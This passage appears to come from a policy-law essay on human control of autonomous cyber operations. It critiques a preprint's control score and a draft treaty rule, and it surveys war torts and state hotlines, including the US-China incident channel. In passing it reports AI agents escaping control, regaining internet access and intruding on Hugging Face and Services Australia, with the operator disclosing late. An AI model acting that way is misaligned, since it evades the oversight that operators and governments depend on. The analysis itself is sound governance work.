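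The second pass mark is misleading. The law forbids aiming an attack at a hospital however well officers supervise the software, even if the system scores 0.99. Nayak and colleagues say that passing does not prove compliance, but a single score makes it easy for officials to assume it does.

The individual scores are also less reliable than their two decimal places suggest. According to the preprint, NotPetya had no built-in abort, so the worm should get 0 for Override on the preprint's own scale, but it gets 0.29. A 0 would lower its total to 0.14. Volt Typhoon gets 0.70 for Audit, although outsiders can hardly know what logs a secret Chinese unit keeps or who reviews them. Volt Typhoon may not belong in the sample at all. The preprint excludes the SolarWinds intrusion because human operators were behind it, and Microsoft described people working by hand at keyboards in Volt Typhoon's intrusions.

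Nayak and colleagues report that three copies of a language model, scoring the same cases independently, gave no real operation more than 0.37, while the preprint's highest score for one was 0.66. These results still support the finding that the real operations had poor human control. However, the copies gave the invented defensive system, the preprint's only example of a system that passes, a failing score of 0.80 to 0.82.

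### Should time count for only a tenth?

Nayak and colleagues call the weights illustrative. They gave Override the largest weight because European AI law and guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross stress the ability to stop a system. They propose a panel of 8 to 15 experts to set the weights properly, but it has not met.

Changing the weights makes almost no difference to Volt Typhoon, because its five scores are so similar that any weighted average must fall between 0.61 and 0.70. A better test would be software that its makers understand perfectly, with known targets, complete logs and a stop button that always works, but whose effects are irreversible as soon as anyone can see them. It would score 1 on four dimensions and 0 on Time. The table compares the preprint's weights with equal weights and with a version that swaps the weights for Time and Override. The pass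 marks assume the same π and *R* as before, but vary with the weighting because they also depend on the weight for Override.

| System | Preprint's weights | Equal weights | Time 0.30, Override 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volt Typhoon | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Viasat attack | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| NotPetya | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Invented system with no time to intervene | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Pass mark | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.86 |

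A hypothetical system that nobody can stop in time passes with an average of 0.90 under the preprint's weights but fails under the other two sets. The preprint also requires a separate check of each dimension, and this system would fail the check on Time. Since the separate checks catch the problem, the average mainly adds a way to be misled.

Raising the weight for Time would not fully solve this, because a stop button and the time to press it are each useless without the other, and adding their scores lets one make up for the other. Multiplying the scores would prevent that, since a 0 for either would make the result 0.

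Another gap in the Time score is that it measures only the intervention window, not how long people take to respond. If the agents' renewed internet access in July 2026 counts as the first visible sign, OpenAI had 76 hours to save Hugging Face's data and would get full marks for Time, even though its staff took more than 11 days to begin stopping the runs. The drills that Kang and colleagues propose would give a better measure.

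### A treaty rule for autonomous systems

Under a proposed treaty rule that uses the score, a state that authorises an autonomous cyber system would be responsible for harm the system causes "within the parameters of its deployment authorisation", whether or not a person chose the individual target. The state could avoid responsibility only by showing both that the system scored above the pass mark when deployed and that the harm came from an action outside the system's programmed limits.

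This would help victims because they would not have to identify a specific obligation that the operation breached, a step at which the dispute over sovereignty now blocks many claims. The state that holds the test records would also have to produce them to use the exception.

However, the wording has a serious flaw. The rule covers only harm within the authorised parameters, while the exception covers only harm outside the programmed ones. If the two sets of limits are the same, the exception can never apply, because it excuses only harm that the rule does not cover. In the invented case, the hospital in C was outside A's authorisation, so the treaty rule would not cover its loss, although A may well be responsible under existing law. NotPetya might be covered, because its makers seem to have set few limits on where it could go. When its restrictions failed, a state that had carefully limited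 its software would then answer under the rule for less of the damage than a state that had set few limits.

Deleting the phrase about parameters would fix this, and states could debate separately whether the exception is too generous. Even under the fixed rule, someone would still have to prove whose software it was. Nayak and colleagues say willing states could adopt their proposals alone, without waiting for a treaty, and so put the reputations of the rest at greater risk. That may work among allies, but the states most often accused of these operations would be the last to join.

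### War torts

Domestic law separates crimes from torts, the civil wrongs for which people pay compensation. In 2016 the American law professor Rebecca Crootof argued that international law needs "war torts", under which a state would pay for its serious violations of the law of war even if no individual was guilty. In a 2022 article she proposed that states also pay for civilian harm from lawful acts in war.

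Liability without proof of fault suits automated operations, because the victim would not have to show that an operator was careless or had time to intervene. The precedent is a 1972 space convention, which makes a state that launches a space object liable on this basis for damage on the ground. When a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite scattered debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about six million Canadian dollars and the Soviet Union paid three million in 1981.

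But everyone knew whose satellite it was, and software is much easier to disown. Liability without fault would therefore cost a state most if it admitted its software went astray and nothing if it hid its part, which could encourage concealment. One remedy would be to charge a state much less if it warned the victim at once. War torts would apply only in armed conflict, so they would not cover an intrusion like the one at Services Australia, or most of the spying and sabotage that states carry out in peacetime.

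### Asking another state to step in

A victim may gain more from quickly reaching someone who can stop the operation than from compensation after the damage. The United Nations opened a global directory for this purpose in May 2024. Each government may name a diplomatic contact and a technical one, and more than 100 governments had joined by 2025. UN officials periodically check that the contacts answer, and have run a practice exercise. Participation is voluntary, and governments don't have to reply within a set time.

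As of early December 2026, there is no published case of a state using the directory to get an operation stopped. This is only weak evidence that the directory is useless, because governments would usually keep such a request private. Without published cases, though, outsiders can't tell how long a reply takes, which is what a victim most needs to know.

The United States and Russia agreed in 2013 to use their nuclear risk centres for messages about cyber incidents. On 31 October 2016, eight days before the American presidential election, the Obama administration used this channel to warn Russia against interfering in the vote. Russia denied interfering. The warning may have deterred something worse, but a channel can't do much when the other side is acting on purpose.

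Governments don't always call each other even after accidents, when doing so should be easier. After the Indian missile crashed in Pakistan in March 2022, Pakistan complained that India had not used the two armies' hotline, and India did not publicly admit the accident until two days later. India eventually dismissed three air force officers. No covert cyber operation in Nayak and colleagues' sample is known to have led to that much individual accountability.

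Even a well-run channel would be too slow for some operations. Suppose a request takes two hours to reach the right person and produce a stop order. At Merck, the order would have come long after the worm had finished spreading. At Hugging Face, two hours would have been fast enough, but the company didn't know whom to call until a week after the intrusion ended. The operator is better placed to call, since it knows what it released, but calling first means admitting to the operation. An agreement that a prompt warning can't be used as evidence of responsibility would make that call easier.

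### The channel between the United States and China

The United States and China announced their own channel in September 2026, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. The White House said it would cover "SI incidents" (for super intelligence, President Trump's preferred term), and the Chinese government called them "AI incidents", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The two governments also set up a regular dialogue, which US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said could cover protocols for uncontrollable autonomous agents and the spread of cyber capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

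By November, the channel was still mostly a plan. Bessent said it would carry prompt notices of serious incidents involving either country's models but gave no start date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). Five days later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that officials still had not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. The governments scheduled their next round of talks for 27 November, according to Taiwan's United Daily News.

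Neither government is publicly known to have used the channel by early December. *Chinese-linked hackers said to be behind recent security breaches* (The Times of Israel, 4 December 2026) relayed a New York Times report that hackers tied to China had probably entered CIA and FBI networks with an advanced AI hacking tool. If the report is right, this was an AI incident between the two countries, but probably a deliberate one that Beijing would have had little reason to announce. The channel seems better suited to cases where a company's agent escapes control. It might not cover a state worm like NotPetya, which used no AI model.

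The more basic problem is that the governments may not know about an escape themselves. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, a commentary for Project Syndicate, that no federal law specifically requires American AI companies to report safety incidents to the government. The White House accord that leading companies signed in September does not require it either. In China the state has more power over companies, but several agencies share supervision. If the victim of the Medicare intrusion had been a Chinese ministry, and OpenAI had told Washington as slowly as it told Services Australia, the alert would have been 83 days late however quickly the two governments could talk.

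After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No written statement from the talks contains the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. It is unclear whether software that disables a foreign server in ten seconds would count as a major operation, or whether an officer's approval months earlier would count as involvement.

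The American and Chinese armed forces have separate talks on crisis communications, and held a two-day meeting in Washington in early November. A memorandum on preventing accidents has moved slowly because American officials disagree about it, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Even a working crisis line would depend on the other side answering. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China declined the Pentagon's request for a call between the two defence ministers.
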